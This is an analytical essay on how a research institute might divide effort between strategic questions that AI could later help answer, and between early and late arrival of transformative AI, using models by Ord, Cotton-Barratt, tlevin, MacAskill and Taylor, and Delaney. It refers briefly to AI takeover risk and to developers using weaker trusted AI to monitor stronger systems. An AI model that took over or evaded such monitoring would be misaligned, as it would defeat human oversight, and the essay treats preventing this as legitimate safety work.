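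For a new field such as macrostrategy, a value between 0.5 and 1 seems most plausible. The space question would then get less than one researcher, unless it is more important than the others.

### Moderate amounts of AI help

Ord acknowledged that his assumption that AI gives either no help or overwhelming help might affect the result, and wasn't sure how best to relax it. One way is to measure AI help in researcher-years and count it as if other people had done the work. Suppose the institute has 16 researcher-years to divide between just the checks and space questions, which are equally important and have logarithmic returns. AI will help only with the space question.

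| AI work on the space question before its need date | Researcher-years the institute should give it |
|---|---|
| None | 8 |
| A 50% chance of 8 researcher-years' worth | 6.7 |
| A 50% chance of an overwhelming amount | 5.3 |
| 8 researcher-years' worth for certain | 4 |
| A 90% chance of an overwhelming amount | 1.5 |
| 16 researcher-years' worth or more for certain | 0 |

If AI were certain to do 16 researcher-years of work on the space question, the best allocation would assign no one to it today. With a 90% chance of practically unlimited AI work, it would still assign some people, because there is a 10% chance that nobody else does the work.

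The average amount of help is therefore a bad guide. The institute should still give the space question about five researcher-years, even though a 50% chance of 1,600 researcher-years of help averages 800, which seems to leave nothing for people to do. To be useful to the director, forecasters should estimate the chance of little or no help rather than the expected amount.

### Work that makes later AI work better

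The calculations so far treat early human work and later AI work as substitutes, but some early work makes the later work more productive. Suppose people have done 10 researcher-years of work on the space question and AI will do another 1,000. One more researcher-year spent answering the question directly would increase the total by 0.1%. If the researcher instead spent the year on concepts and marking criteria that made the AI's work 2% more productive, the gain would be equivalent to 20 researcher-years. With logarithmic returns, that gain is worth about a fifth of what one extra researcher-year would be worth if no AI help were coming.

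If early work keeps a fraction *b* of its usual value when AI help arrives, the factor in the share rule becomes

1 − *q* + *qb*.

If *b* is 0.2, the factor rises from 0.5 to 0.6 for the treaty question and from 0.1 to 0.28 for the space question. The institute would then put 8.5 researchers on checks, 5.1 on the treaty and 2.4 on space. The space question would get more than twice as many researchers as before, even though AI help is no less likely.

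That assumes the same work is useful whether or not AI help arrives. Sometimes a researcher must choose between an answer that people can use without AI and a guide that is useful only to AI systems. As a share of the answer's usual value, the answer is worth 1 − *q* and the guide is worth *qb*. If *b* is 0.2, the guide is worth more once *q* exceeds 83%. At 90%, the guide is worth 0.18 and the answer 0.1. Ord's argument for early course setting also applies, because a small correction is worth more when a lot of work will follow it.

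The 2% is only an illustration, and *b* could be negative if the guide is misleading. But even if AI help were certain, a small positive effect would be enough to justify some early work.

### Discounting or conditioning?

Cotton-Barratt, who co-wrote the essay Ord was commenting on, agreed with the mathematics but was sceptical of treating *q* as a "haircut" on the value of a topic. He thought that if today's work matters mainly in worlds without timely AI help, it might be important to condition on those worlds explicitly, by asking what would be most useful in them. Ord agreed that this is technically correct but wasn't sure how much difference it makes. He thought conditioning was fairly easy while working on a project, by imagining that no AI advice will arrive in time, but harder when choosing between topics.

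A project's expected value is

(1 − *q*) × its value without AI help + *q* × its value with AI help.

Both methods give 1 − *q* times the ordinary estimate if the project is worthless when AI help arrives and worth its ordinary estimate when it doesn't. They can disagree if the director can infer something else about the world from the absence of AI help.

For example, suppose a full theory of how to divide up the resources of other star systems seems to be worth 10. With *q* at 90%, a simple discount makes it worth 1. But the most likely reason for having no AI help might be that governments suddenly open treaty talks in 2029. Diplomats with a few weeks to prepare couldn't absorb a full theory, so it might be worth only 4 to them, while a short clause that postpones any permanent division might be worth 20. The 10% chance of having no AI help reduces these values to 0.4 for the theory and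 2 for the clause. The simple discount therefore overrates the theory, and a director who relies on it has no reason to think of the clause.

*Which questions can't we punt?* allows for this kind of project. It counts questions that assume the issue arises early among the timely parts of a late-stage area, and it warns that such scenarios may be quite unlike the ones people usually imagine.

Leverage can also differ from the ordinary estimate. If an extra researcher-year does twice as much good without AI help as that estimate assumes, the factor at a *q* of 90% is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. The space question's weight then doubles, and the institute would give it 1.9 researchers instead of one. If leverage is only half the ordinary estimate, the factor is 0.05 and the institute would give it half a researcher.

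Cotton-Barratt expected worlds without timely AI help to go significantly worse, but was unsure whether people have more or less leverage in them. That probably depends on why the help is missing. If AI is good at engineering but poor at political judgement, everyone lacks good AI advice, and a human analysis might be the best available. If one company has excellent strategic tools and keeps them to itself, its leaders may ignore an outside institute's work.

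AI help with one question can also change the leverage of work on another. Suppose the outcome depends on the product of how well people handle the checks question and how well they handle the space question. For example, a good plan for space may achieve little if governments seize unchecked power. *When causes multiply* shows that in this case each cause should get resources in proportion to its output elasticity, the percentage improvement in the outcome from a 1% increase in spending on that cause. If the elasticities are equal and there is no AI help, the split is even, as it is under the logarithmic rule.

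The prospect of AI help has a much larger effect when causes multiply. Suppose both elasticities are 0.5, and there is a 50% chance that AI does 100 times as much work on the space question as people have done. When it does, the space factor becomes about ten times larger, and so does the value of doing well on checks, so the worlds in which AI solves the space question get more weight. Out of 16 researchers, the space question should get only 1.3, compared with 5.3 if the two causes added together. The case for early-stage work grows stronger the more a good future depends on several things going right at once.

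The institute could also try to make timely AI help more likely. Cotton-Barratt saw this as a possible source of leverage, and Ord agreed it could be important. Suppose the space question will turn out 50 points better if AI help arrives. Raising *q* by one percentage point is then worth half a point. To be worth as much when *q* is 90%, human research would have to improve the outcome by five points if AI help doesn't arrive.

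### The numbers nobody has measured

Nobody has measured *q* for any of these questions, and the dates used in the need-date test to estimate it are also guesses. Errors matter most when *q* is high, because raising it from 50% to 55% reduces a question's factor by a tenth, while raising it from 90% to 95% halves the factor. Forecasters could start by estimating something narrower, such as the chance that outside researchers will have had a year's access to AI that meets Epoch's standard for research design before any government proposes treaty language about other star systems.

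The shape of returns is also unknown. Cotton-Barratt suggests estimating the value of research from a field's past growth. If spending on medical research grows by 3% a year and healthy life expectancy rises by six months a decade, each 3% increase in total resources adds about 0.6 months of healthy life. This method assumes logarithmic returns, and macrostrategy has no measure of progress comparable to healthy life expectancy.

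The director doesn't need very accurate numbers. We can measure how serious a mistake is by how many of the 16 researchers the institute could lose and still do as well, if it divided the rest correctly.

| Mistake | Cost, in researchers |
|---|---|
| Using a *q* of 0.5 for the space question when it is 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Using 0.9 when it is 0.5 | 2.6 |
| Using the logarithmic rule when *η* is 0.5 | 0.8 |
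| Using the logarithmic rule when *η* is 2 | 2.4 |

None of these mistakes wastes more than about a sixth of the institute's effort. Gan finds something similar in a model of an AI company that divides its computing power among safety research, capability research and customers. The company loses little by committing to fixed shares before anyone knows how well safety research works, unless the safety work also advances capabilities.

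Giving a question nothing could be a much bigger mistake, but these formulas can't measure how big. When *η* is 1 or more, they give infinite value to the first bit of work on an untouched question, as a reader of the Pareto essay pointed out.

A director who can't decide between two values of *q* can use their average, weighted by how likely each one seems, because the expected value of early work is proportional to 1 − *q*. If 0.5 and 0.9 seem equally likely for the space question, the director can use 0.7. With logarithmic returns, the checks question then gets 8.9 researchers, the treaty question 4.4 and the space question 2.7.

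## How should effort be divided between early and late arrival of transformative AI?

If transformative AI arrives in 2029, the people preparing for it today will have done much of the total preparation. If it arrives in 2049, their share will be small, because people now at school will have added decades of work, probably with AI help. Returns to research diminish, so an extra year of work does more good if AI arrives early than if it arrives late. Anyone dividing effort between the two scenarios has to weigh this advantage along with the probability of each scenario and the other differences between them.

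### Two models from 2015

In 2015, Cotton-Barratt worked out a way to divide AI safety research effort between early and late arrival. He compared a "soon" problem, in which roughly human-level AI arrives within 20 years, with a "later" problem, in which it arrives in 20 to 70 years. Almost everyone thought the later problem was more likely, but many more people would have a chance to work on it.

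In his first model, the value of a little extra work on a problem is the probability (*p*) of facing that problem times the chance that the extra work solves it. Nobody knows how hard either problem is, so he assumes logarithmic returns. The chance that extra work solves the problem is then proportional to *n*/*r*, where *r* is all the work the problem will receive before people need a solution, and *n* is how relevant today's work will turn out to be. Dividing the value of work on the soon problem (*S*) by the value of work on the later one (*L*) gives

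*p*(*S*)/*p*(*L*) × *n*(*S*)/*n*(*L*) × *r*(*L*)/*r*(*S*).

Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute to estimate each ratio and the ratio of work already done on the two problems (*h*), which he needed for a second model.

| Ratio | Estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, soon to later | Eight, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| Relevance of today's work, soon to later | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
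| Total work by the time of need, later to soon | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
| Work already done, later to soon | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

With the medians, the first model gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10, or about 3.3. An extra year of work on the soon problem was worth about three times as much as a year on the later one, even though the soon problem was less than a quarter as likely.

That model assumes that work done today has no effect on how much other people do. The second goes to the opposite extreme and assumes that work attracts more work, so the total grows exponentially, and someone who raises it by 1% today leaves it 1% higher ever after. With logarithmic returns, a total that is 1% higher is worth the same whenever people need the solution. The time available then stops mattering, and the value of an extra year depends on how large a percentage it adds to the work already done. The ratio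 becomes

*p*(*S*)/*p*(*L*) × *h*(*L*)/*h*(*S*),

which is 0.22 × 3, or about 0.66, so work on the later problem was worth half as much again.

The disagreement comes from whether an extra year of research now attracts more research later. Suppose people have done 100 researcher-years of work on the later problem and the total will eventually reach 10,000. An extra year adds 0.01% to the final total if it attracts nobody, and 1% if it grows in proportion to the rest of the work. On the soon problem, with 33 researcher-years so far and 1,000 by the end, an extra year adds 0.1% or 3%. Growth therefore makes the extra year 100 times as valuable on the later problem but only 30 times as valuable on the soon one, because work on the later problem has more time to grow.

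Cotton-Barratt chose models that err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them. He concluded that neither problem was several orders of magnitude better to work on than the other, so an unusually good project on one would often beat an ordinary project on the other. The estimates varied much more than the two models did. The first model gives 0.12 with all the lowest answers and 153 with all the highest, though perhaps nobody held all the extreme views at once.

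He also thought that, without a model, people would probably do too little work on the soon problem. Close and concrete dangers attract attention, which favours the soon problem, but he thought the fear of looking silly was probably stronger. Someone who spends 20 years preparing for an event with a 1% chance will almost certainly seem, in hindsight, to have wasted those years.

### What has changed since 2015

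The boundary between "soon" and "later" is now 2035. Ord's current distribution implies perhaps a 40% chance that transformative AI arrives before then and about the same chance that it arrives in the following 50 years, so the ratio of the "soon" probability to the "later" probability has risen from 0.22 to about 1. On Kokotajlo's distribution, the ratio would be at least 2.

The division of past work has probably changed too. In 2015, the median respondent thought people had done three times as much work on the later problem as on the earlier one. Ord observes that there are now many more calls for work aimed at very early arrival than at late arrival. If people have done twice as much work on early scenarios, the ratio of late to early work is 0.5.

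If the other two ratios have stayed the same, the first model gives 1 × 1.5 × 10 = 15 and the second gives 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. The models differed by a factor of five in 2015, and with these inputs they differ by a factor of 30. Early arrival has become more likely, which raises the value of early-scenario work in both models, but in the second model the extra attention to early scenarios more than cancels this gain for anyone joining now.

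The first model probably fits the present better than it did 2015. Much of the new interest in AI's risks comes from people's experience of AI products and from governments' reactions to them, and one more research paper adds little to it. AI researchers would also add to the later total without being recruited. But recruitment still works, so an institute that trains new staff should give the second model some weight.

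### From relative value to shares

A value ratio of 3.3 means that people should move to the soon problem until an extra year of work is equally valuable on both problems, not that the soon problem should get 3.3 times as much work. In the first model, this point comes when total work on the soon problem is 0.22 × 1.5 = 0.33 times the total on the later one. The median respondent expected the soon problem to get only a tenth as much work as the later one. The soon problem was therefore badly neglected, but its proper share was about a quarter of all the work.

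Knowing which scenario is neglected helps a field decide where to shift effort, but the best overall split doesn't depend on neglect. Neglect does affect how one community should divide its own effort if outsiders will work on a problem whatever the community decides. Suppose a community has 100 researcher-years to divide, and the best overall split is one part for early arrival to three parts for late arrival.

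| Work outsiders will do on the later problem | Community's work on the soon problem | Community's work on the later problem |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 75 |
| 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 200 | 75 | 25 |
| 300 or more | 100 | 0 |

People who agree on the probabilities can therefore want opposite portfolios. Someone who expects governments and universities to take AI seriously in the 2030s can aim almost everything at early arrival, while someone who expects them to lose interest after a stock market crash should aim most of today's work at late arrival. As with AI help, outside work that may never come counts for much less than its average amount.

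### Weighting dates by importance and leverage

Cotton-Barratt's models divide the future by when AI arrives. In *Timelines to what?*, tlevin proposes dividing it by when people will make the decisions that matter most. People have probably already made some of those decisions. Others will come shortly before or after the first AI that could threaten human survival. If humanity gets through that period, it will still have to decide how to use what AI makes possible.

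The weights come from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he put the full automation of AI research and development at around 2030 or 2031. But he gave tlevin later dates for important decisions, with only 15% of the importance falling before 2029 and 40% after 2036.

The next step is to multiply each period's importance by the leverage that work done now has over it. tlevin argues, also following Greenblatt, that this leverage is greater for early dates because fewer people will have started to work on the problem, and because the work is easier to aim well when we probably know which companies, countries, techniques and political leaders will be involved. tlevin's illustrative leverage multipliers are 3 for the years before 2029, 1 for 2029 to 2036, and 1/3 for the years after 2036.

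| Period | Importance | Leverage | Product | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 45 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 25 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 20 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13 | 13% |

These weights reverse the advice to the person choosing between a policy job in January 2027 and a two-year master's degree that makes each later year 40% more useful. The degree stops making a difference after 2036, so only the first three periods matter. If we weight them by importance alone, starting work immediately scores 15 + 25 + 20 = 60, and taking the degree scores 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63. If we include leverage, the degree still scores 63, but starting immediately scores 45 + 25 + 20 = 90. Starting immediately is then the better choice, which tlevin compares to reaching a fire at once with a weaker hose.

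The decision depends heavily on the multiplier for the years before 2029. The two options tie when it is 1.2. When it is 3, the degree would have to double the student's later usefulness, instead of raising it by 40%, to be worth the delay. The multipliers are very rough. They are adapted from the median answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 internal survey by Coefficient Giving, and tlevin thinks it quite possible that they are "totally wrong". With multipliers of 1.5 and two-thirds, the years before 2029 would get 24% of the weight and the years after 2036 28%. With multipliers of 10 and a tenth, those shares would be 75% and 2%.

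The final column is also hard to use for dividing up a whole field, because part of the factor of three reflects how few people work on early scenarios, and that part shrinks as more people do. The 44% is therefore a better guide for someone deciding what to do next than for a funder deciding how the field should eventually be divided. tlevin suspects that the AI safety field's present division isn't especially far from these shares.

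Sorting questions by when decisions will be made, rather than by when AI will arrive, suits the institute's two questions. The checks question belongs in the first row whether transformative AI arrives in 2028 or 2045. The space question probably belongs in the last row even if AI arrives next year. In that case, its low multiplier is easy to justify, because negotiators in 2040 would have had more than a decade of help from advanced AI.

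### What success would be worth

Preventing an AI takeover in 2028 achieves more if the world that survives is a good one. MacAskill and Mia Taylor take this into account when comparing early and late arrival in *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, a Forethought research note published in January 2026. They consider three dates for the full automation of AI research and development: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045.

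In the 2027 scenario, one of today's leading American companies develops transformative AI first, progress is then very fast, and the rest of the world looks much as it does now. In the 2035 scenario, governments and companies have had years to get used to AI, but a crash or a new technique may have replaced today's leading companies, and China may be ahead. In the 2045 scenario, China and the United States are equally likely to lead, and progress after full automation is probably slower, which leaves more time to use human-level AI on the remaining problems.

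MacAskill and Taylor then separate two ways to improve the long-term future. If *P* is the chance of avoiding an AI takeover and *V* is the value of the future without one, the expected value is *P* × *V*, ignoring the value of a future after a takeover. Work to prevent takeover raises *P*, and its "takeover impact" is *V* times the increase in *P*. Work to improve a future without a takeover, such as preventing coups or improving public debate, raises *V*, and its "trajectory impact" is *P* times the increase in *V*.

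To estimate *V*, they assume that nearly all the value lies in futures close to the best possible one. They then multiply four probabilities, each conditional on avoiding takeover and on the rows above it.

| Probability of | Taylor: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
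| Avoiding other catastrophes | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Giving power to people with good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Avoiding failures of reflection or of combining different values | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| **Value of the future** | **0.21** | **0.27** | **0.14** | **0.044** | **0.068** | **0.043** |

Taylor's four figures for 2045 multiply to 0.16 rather than 0.14, but this doesn't change the order. Taylor and MacAskill both give the 2035 scenario the most valuable future. A future without takeover is worth 29% more in that scenario than in the 2027 one on Taylor's numbers, and 54% more on MacAskill's. Leaving probability aside, someone should therefore prioritize the 2027 scenario only if they could reduce takeover risk by at least that much more in it.

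Concentration of power explains part of the peak. In the 2027 scenario, Taylor gives the United States an 85% chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage (enough power to dominate everyone else) and China a 10% chance. Taylor puts the risk of a coup at about 22% if the United States gains this advantage, and the risk of extreme concentration at about 50% if China does. The total risk is 0.85 × 22% + 0.10 × 50%, or about 24%. By 2035 the American coup risk falls to 10%, but China's chance of dominance rises to 30%, and the total is about 20%. By 2045 China's chance is 50%, which raises the total above 25%.

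The authors trust the idea of comparing values more than the results. They warn that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have made the earliest scenario the most valuable. If Taylor had given the 2027 scenario the same last two probabilities as the 2035 one, its value would have risen from 0.21 to 0.26, just below the 0.27 for 2035. Both authors call most of the numbers in those rows "illegible guesses" or say they are unsure of them.

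### Direct workers, funders and coups

MacAskill and Taylor give researchers and funders different advice about work against takeover. Experienced people who can start today can probably reduce risk much more if transformative AI arrives early, enough to outweigh the lower value of the future in that scenario. Takeover risk is higher in the early scenario, partly because developers would have less time to use weaker, trusted AI systems to monitor stronger ones, and few other people would be working to reduce it.

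The authors recommend that funders, by contrast, aim closer to 2035. If transformative AI arrives early, there is hardly time to hire and train enough people to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully. By 2035 organisations will have had time to grow, and a slower transition makes it more likely that funders can pay for AI labour. The authors also note that the effective altruism community has grown by 10% to 25% a year. If that continued, its resources would be two to six times as large by 2035 as in 2027, and six to 55 times as large by 2045, though the movement could also shrink or drift from its aims.

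For work on improving the future if there is no takeover, they tentatively recommend focusing on scenarios as late as 2045. Takeover is probably less likely in those scenarios, so improvements are less likely to be wasted. They aren't sure whether improvements would be easier or harder to make. Researchers would understand the problems better, but the AI safety community would probably have less influence over a government project or a project in China than it has over today's American companies.

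That general advice fits the space question much better than the checks question. Suppose institutional safeguards could remove the whole risk of an American coup. On Taylor's figures, this would raise the chance of avoiding extreme concentration of power by 0.85 × 22%, or about 19 percentage points, in the 2027 scenario, but by only 0.35 × 7%, or about 2.5 points, in the 2045 one. After multiplying by the other three rows, the gain in the value of the future is about ten times as large in the early scenario. A lower chance of survival in the early scenario is unlikely to offset a tenfold difference. The serious objection is that nobody could put such safeguards in place by the end of 2027, which is only 13 months away.

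These comparisons omit the probability of each scenario by design. Given Taylor's values, a researcher who could reduce takeover risk twice as much in the 2027 scenario as in the 2035 scenario should still work on the 2035 scenario if it were more than about 1.6 times as likely.

### How pessimism changes the answer

Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, gives a reason why the people most frightened of AI might concentrate on its late arrival, contrary to what one might expect. If catastrophe is very likely, humanity survives mostly in worlds where AI arrives late, and extra effort may be able to change the outcome there. If catastrophe is unlikely overall, most of the danger probably lies in unusually early scenarios, so someone who wants to prevent it should concentrate on those.

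Suppose an optimist and a pessimist both think there is a 20% chance that transformative AI arrives within five years. The optimist thinks there is a 70% chance that things go well if it arrives by then and a 95% chance if it arrives later. Early arrival then accounts for 0.2 × 30% = 6 percentage points of catastrophe risk and late arrival for 0.8 × 5% = 4 points, so most of the risk comes from early arrival. The pessimist puts the chance of a good outcome at 2% if arrival is early and 20% if it is late, so almost all of the pessimist's chance of a good outcome (16 of 16.4 percentage points) comes from late arrival.

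Delaney refers to a logistic model of success, an S-shaped curve on which the effect of a little extra work is proportional to *s*(1 − *s*), where *s* is the existing chance of success. For the optimist, this product is 0.21 in the early scenario and about 0.05 in the late one. Multiplying by each scenario's probability gives the two almost equal weight. For the pessimist, the product is 0.02 early and 0.16 late, and the same multiplication gives the late scenario about 33 times the weight of the early one.

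Delaney gives other reasons to focus on late arrival. Many people in AI safety are young and will have more influence in ten years. The Trump administration may also be unusually unlikely to adopt AI safety rules, so political work may have better prospects under a later government. In favor of focusing on early arrival, he notes that it is easier to plan for than a distant future built on unfamiliar techniques. He finds the case for focusing on early arrival slightly stronger and suggests acting as if transformative AI will arrive at about the 30th percentile of one's own distribution, though he calls this very simplistic. That would be around 2033 for Ord and around the beginning of 2029 for Kokotajlo.

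### Early work first, late work afterwards

Even someone who gives both scenarios equal weight might do the early-scenario work first. Delaney argues that if AI turns out to be far off, there will be time to change plans, but if it turns out to be close, someone who has been preparing for the 2040s won't have that time. An institute that spends 2027 to 2031 on early scenarios and the next five years on late ones can be useful in both. If it reversed the order, it would finish the early-scenario work too late to use it.

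Some of the research aimed at early arrival would also remain useful if AI takes longer. MacAskill and Taylor point out that such research builds a community of researchers who can move to other problems. Research aimed at late arrival is harder to reuse if AI comes early, since it may depend on guesses about a world that never comes about.

The argument fails for projects that take a fixed number of years. Delaney's example is community building, which nobody can rush at the end. The director could therefore put off most research on late scenarios but start the slow projects now, even when both are meant for AI arriving in the same decade.

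Some of the work meant for early scenarios may take too long to be useful in them. Several leaders of AI companies forecast human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, and according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), many of the preparations it recommends might not mature by then. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, a three-year programme to set up an independent testing agency would finish too late, however urgent its purpose. The director should therefore judge it against other preparations for the 2030s.

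### Are specialists already betting on early arrival?

Ord accepts putting extra weight on early scenarios. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, he strongly recommends that governments, academics and civil society do more to prepare for early arrival, because the world would be least ready then. He compares a minister who picks whichever plausible date is most convenient to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as normal.

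He worries about people who already work on the transition to advanced AI. They give early arrival extra weight, and he suspects that some act as if it will happen. He isn't sure, because it is hard to see everyone's work at once. David Manheim, commenting on *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, has the same impression. He thinks people treat the outcome they consider most likely as certain, and so undervalue research that would matter a great deal if superintelligence took longer.

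A plan for late arrival also has to suit a different world. If transformative AI comes in 2035, another American president will be in office, and AI techniques may have changed as much as they did between 2017 and 2026, the period in which large language models first appeared. Ord therefore advises people who take late arrival seriously to rely less on details of today's politics and industry, and to consider plans that wouldn't work at present. He also advises against statements that would discredit the people who made them if the 2020s end without a transformation. In 2015, Cotton-Barratt had the same concern about a field that seemed too confident that AI was coming soon.

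Long projects can still be worth starting. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect. He puts the chance that transformative AI arrives within five years at only one in five, so a new book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have, though he once thought there was no longer time for another one. He is also encouraged by his experience with Giving What We Can, a group whose members pledge part of their income to effective charities. It began in 2009 and now has more than 10,000 members.

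A book looks less attractive on tlevin's weights. If it starts to have an effect at the end of 2031 and importance is spread evenly within each period, it misses all the decisions before 2029 and three-quarters of those from 2029 to 2032. It keeps about 66% of its value if we count importance alone, and about 38% if we include leverage. With leverage included, an author should write the book only if it would be at least about 2.6 times as good as something that could have an effect immediately.

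Ord also notes that AI safety and governance are more neglected now than they will be later, and that this sometimes matters more than the chance that a project finishes too late. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it is still the best about half the time once AI timelines are taken into account, because a person's best option is often several times better than their second best.

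### When each weighting would be right

Weighting scenarios by probability alone makes sense for work that would be equally useful in all of them. On Ord's estimate of a one in five chance of arrival within five years, early scenarios would get more than half of someone's effort only if work aimed at them had over four times the leverage of work aimed at later ones.

That much leverage is plausible for a researcher who can finish something useful before 2029 on a problem few others will take up in time, if success is uncertain but not hopeless. It is much less plausible for a new graduate or a large foundation. It is also implausible for someone who thinks early arrival means almost certain disaster, unless they can point to a particular measure that would change this.

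Planning for transformative AI to arrive in the mid-2030s suits funders if their money will still have influence then and they can buy AI labour. People working on the quality of the future are better suited to planning for arrival in the 2040s, if today's choices will still have an effect after 20 years of other people's work.

Ord's call for more long projects depends on how specialists divide their effort now. Nobody has measured this, though Delaney suggests that someone should. The results could change the advice even if everyone's forecasts stayed the same. If 60% of the field's work already helps only with decisions before 2029, then even under tlevin's weights, it would be better to move people towards work on later decisions. If the figure is 20%, it would be better to move them towards work on the earlier ones.

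## Should a plan bet on one assumption or hedge?

### Is timely AI help a safe assumption?

A director who leaves the space question for later is betting that good AI strategic analysis will arrive in time. Cotton-Barratt, who co-wrote the essay on punting, assumes by default that AI will improve people's capacity for strategy before they need it, and then considers how things might go differently. Ord gives that scenario no special status.

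Cotton-Barratt expects the tools to come early because they are an obvious thing to build and many people will want them. He also notes that the things people will eventually want to do with advanced AI differ enormously in difficulty. For example, settling other galaxies is much harder than working out how to share them. He allows that people may not do every useful thing as soon as it becomes possible, but he thinks that once something is very easy, it can be more than 90% likely that somebody will do it. He suggests that someone living before the industrial revolution could reasonably have predicted that humanity would have far more capacity to think about space strategy before anyone went to the Moon.

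That prediction would have been right. Governments even agreed on the Outer Space Treaty in 1967, two years before the first crewed Moon landing. But the analogy works best for decisions that must wait for difficult engineering, and a government can propose a permanent division of the stars before it can reach any of them.

Ord accepts that timely help from AI might be 90% likely for some questions, but he doesn't think there are many. Besides the risks that the answer is needed early or that AI is slow to acquire the right skills, he worries that researchers outside the AI companies might not get the tools. If these were the only three risks, and they were independent and equally likely, each would have to be less than about 3.5% likely for timely help to be 90% likely. Each probability could be higher if the risks tended to occur together, for example because a sudden breakthrough inside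 one secretive company would cause all three.

In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), an interview for 80,000 Hours, Ord describes another possible delay, between training a superintelligence and its being ready for some jobs. He compares a newly trained superintelligence to a brilliant graduate, who might be the best applicant for any entry-level job but still wouldn't be ready to run Apple. Some skills come from living through mistakes, conflicts and business cycles, and running more copies of an AI doesn't let it experience events that haven't happened yet. He guesses that the delay could be anywhere from six months to 20 years, depending on the job. The delay matters more for advice on handling a particular government than for the concepts behind a fair division of the stars.

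Ord's doubts therefore apply most to questions that a few governments could suddenly need answered, and least to the details of a settlement that nobody can carry out for decades. Cotton-Barratt, too, would bet only part of the portfolio on the default assumption, and only on work that wouldn't be actively harmful if the assumption turned out to be wrong.

A default gives planners a specific world to think through, and they may notice useful projects that they would miss if they thought about an average of many worlds. But they may also treat any failure they forget to list as impossible. Someone who plans from Cotton-Barratt's default should therefore set aside some probability for failures that nobody has thought of.

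### Why expected value favours betting

Uncertainty alone is no reason to spread effort across several projects. If returns are constant, the expected value of any split is a weighted average of the projects' expected values, so it can't be higher than that of the best project.

*On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) describes a donor, Mustafa, who has $1,000 to give to two health charities. He thinks each has a 50% chance of doing no good in the long run. If he splits the money, the chance that all of it is wasted might fall from 50% to 25%. But if one charity does slightly more good per dollar in expectation, every dollar he gives to the other lowers the expected total good.

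Spreading effort across projects produces more value when returns diminish. Suppose an early-stage project would be worth 10 with all of an institute's effort, and a late-stage project would be worth 8. With constant returns, the early project should get everything. With square-root returns, giving the late project 39% of the effort is best and raises the total value from 10 to 12.8. The best split is the same whether the late project is certain to be worth 8 or has an even chance of being worth 16 or nothing.

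People diversify their savings because losing everything would hurt them more than doubling their money would help. A single institute rarely has this reason to hedge, because it does such a small part of all the good in the world that the last unit of good it does is worth about as much as the first.

### One researcher and the whole field

Cotton-Barratt (2017) recommended a portfolio approach to AI in a talk to effective altruists. He described four scenarios, in which transformative AI arrives within 10 years, in 10 to 25 years, in 25 to 60 years, or later. He advised against doing only things that seem useful in all of them, because people may notice the best opportunities only when they picture one scenario in detail. For example, someone who imagines AI arriving very soon might ask the few people who could influence it what would help them.

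He suggested that the community pool its estimates of each scenario's probability, its leverage and how quickly returns diminish, and then discuss the ideal portfolio. Each person can then ask where the community falls short of that portfolio and what they are relatively good at. He illustrated this with Harry Potter, Ron and Hermione, who have three tasks to share. Hermione is the best at all three, but she can do only one.

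Suppose a field of 100 people should ideally have 70 working on early-stage questions and 30 on late-stage ones, but actually has 90 and 10. With logarithmic returns, a new researcher would do nearly four times as much good working on late-stage questions as on early-stage ones. A researcher who copied the ideal portfolio, spending 70% of their time on early-stage questions, would do about half as much good as one who worked only on late-stage questions. Specialists also learn more about their subject than people who divide their time between five subjects.

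Filling a gap can go wrong if too many people try to fill it. This field needs 20 people to move away from early-stage questions, and if 50 do, too few will be left working on them. A single researcher can mostly ignore this risk, but an institute with 16 people can't, because only a few dozen people do this kind of work. The institute should move people gradually and tell other groups what it plans to do, and it may well end up with some people working on early-stage questions and others filling the gap.

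Ord gives similar advice in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*. He thinks governments and the safety community should make sure somebody is preparing for each plausible arrival date, but no one person needs to prepare for all of them. He returns to the example of a town beside a volcano, which this time might erupt within a year or not for a decade. The town needs an evacuation plan in case the eruption comes soon, and earthworks to divert the lava in case there is time to build them. An engineer who is good at earthworks doesn't have to help with the evacuation plan.

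Some bets make sense for a few people but would be foolish if everyone made them. Ord thinks there is no point in trying to build a European alternative for advanced AI if the technology is two years away, but that this could be the most important project of all if it is ten years away. He thinks it is a mistake to treat one date as certain and let everyone else make the same bet.

### One choice under several rules

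The usual rules for choosing under uncertainty give different answers even in very simple cases. Suppose the director can divide the institute's effort between two projects, both with constant returns. Each would do the following amount of good if it got all the effort.

| | No AI help in time | AI help in time |
|---|---|---|
| Early-stage project | 10 | 10 |
| Late-stage project | 16 | 0 |

If *q* is again the chance that AI help arrives in time, the late project has an expected value of 16 × (1 − *q*). This is higher than the early project's 10 when *q* is below 0.375, and lower when *q* is above it.

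The maximin rule is to choose the option with the best worst case, whatever the probabilities. It favors the early project, which is always worth at least 10, over the late one, which might be worth nothing. The main objection to the rule is that it would favor the early project even if AI help had only a 1% chance of arriving in time, even though the late project would then have an expected value of 15.8.

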